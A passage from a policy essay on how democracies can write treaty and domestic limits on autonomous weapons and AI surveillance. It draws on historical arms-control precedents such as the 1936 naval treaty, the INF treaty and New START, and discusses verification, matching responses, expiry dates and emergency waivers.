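Rivals can more easily agree on behaviour that both sides can see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea that barred their warships and aircraft from simulating attacks on each other or obstructing each other's formations. It needed no inspectors, since each captain could see what the other ship did. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. Such an agreement could, for instance, limit how close an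 uncrewed ship may come to a foreign warship, whatever software it runs. It would prevent some accidents but wouldn't guarantee that a human approves strikes once fighting starts.

So a battlefield limit that matters to both armies will probably remain hard to verify for some time. That leaves a democracy with limits it can safely keep even if its rival cheats, and limits whose wording protects it if cheating occurs.

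### How to write a limit that a rival might break

In 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to build no battleship above 35,000 tons, but allowed themselves to exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty did so. Japan had walked out of the talks. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building bigger ships, and it refused to answer. They treated the refusal as sufficient grounds to raise their limit, and set it at 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact building two battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

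They did not have to prove that Japan was building larger ships. An AI treaty would benefit from a similar rule, because proof of a software change may never emerge, and publishing it could reveal how a spy obtained it. The treaty could require each side to answer certain questions or produce a sealed log on request. If one side refused, the other could drop the limit. A government looking for an excuse to drop the limit might ask questions that nobody could safely answer. Agreeing on the questions and a deadline for replies in advance would reduce this risk.

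When a treaty allows no response to a violation short of leaving, the injured side may do nothing for years. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it stayed in the treaty until 2019. Leaving was such a drastic step that the United States was tempted to wait. An AI agreement could instead let each side match a violation. If China fielded a banned type of autonomous weapon, the United States could field a comparable type and keep to the other limits.

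A democracy's security depends mostly on how long it would be exposed if its rival cheated. Suppose it takes 12 months to discover the cheating and another 18 to build and field the missing weapon. The democracy would be at a disadvantage for 30 months. If it had already developed and tested the weapon and trained a few units to use it, fielding might take 2 months, reducing the total to 14. So if only the democracy complies, a limit on deployment that permits research and training is much safer than a complete ban. But it reassures the rival less, because an army that is ready to field the weapon within two months can appear to be planning to do so.

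An expiry date protects against a different mistake, which is keeping a limit after the technology has changed. It forces the legislature to reconsider the limit, which ends unless the legislature renews it. That default can be harmful too. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. Rules that are still useful but need adjusting would be better suited to a required review every two years, with the limit continuing unless the legislature votes to end it.

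For limits on domestic use, the expiry date should apply to the government's power rather than to the limit. Congress has done this with Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' messages, which lapses every few years unless it is renewed. An agency that wants to keep such a power has to explain to elected politicians how it has used it.

Emergency waivers help when an army can't wait for a vote. The directive on autonomous weapons already allows a waiver, and the proposed duty to tell Congress within 30 days would make it harder to abuse. A stricter version could also limit each waiver to named weapons in a named theatre of war and end it after 60 days unless Congress extended it. An army under attack could still use the waiver for the first two months without waiting for a vote.

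Waivers are much more dangerous in domestic law. A leader who wants to seize power will usually claim an emergency, as Yoon did in South Korea, so if he can waive a limit in an emergency, he can remove it when people need it most. If a surveillance law needs an exception for urgent threats, a judge could review each use within days, and the exception should not cover robots or drones used against the country's own people.

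### Why limits at home seldom need a treaty

A ban on profiling citizens can make sense for a democracy even if China profiles everyone, as the payoffs in the formal models showed. Chinese police cameras do not threaten American soldiers, and putting such cameras in American cities would not protect them. A mutual ban would also be hard to verify, because China is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its police stations.

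Checking is also easier at home, because judges, auditors and members of an intelligence committee can look at secret records without handing them to an enemy. This mostly removes Coe and Vaynman's problem, unless the overseers leak or a foreign spy obtains the logs they read.

There are exceptions, such as a surveillance ban so broad that it hinders the hunt for foreign spies. A treaty wouldn't solve this, because China won't stop spying in exchange for the US making its own warrants easier to get. A narrower law, with a clear exception for court-supervised investigations of foreign agents, would help more. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts have helped Chinese facial recognition companies grow. A democracy that forgoes such contracts loses some of that growth, though it could support its AI companies in other ways.

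Weapons that an army could use both at home and abroad need more care. A geofence that stops armed drones from working over American cities would not restrict a commander in the Taiwan Strait, provided that an enemy can't trigger it with false location signals. The United States could adopt it without China's agreement. A cap on how many drones one officer may command would also apply in the strait, so the army would want to know whether its opponent had the same cap.
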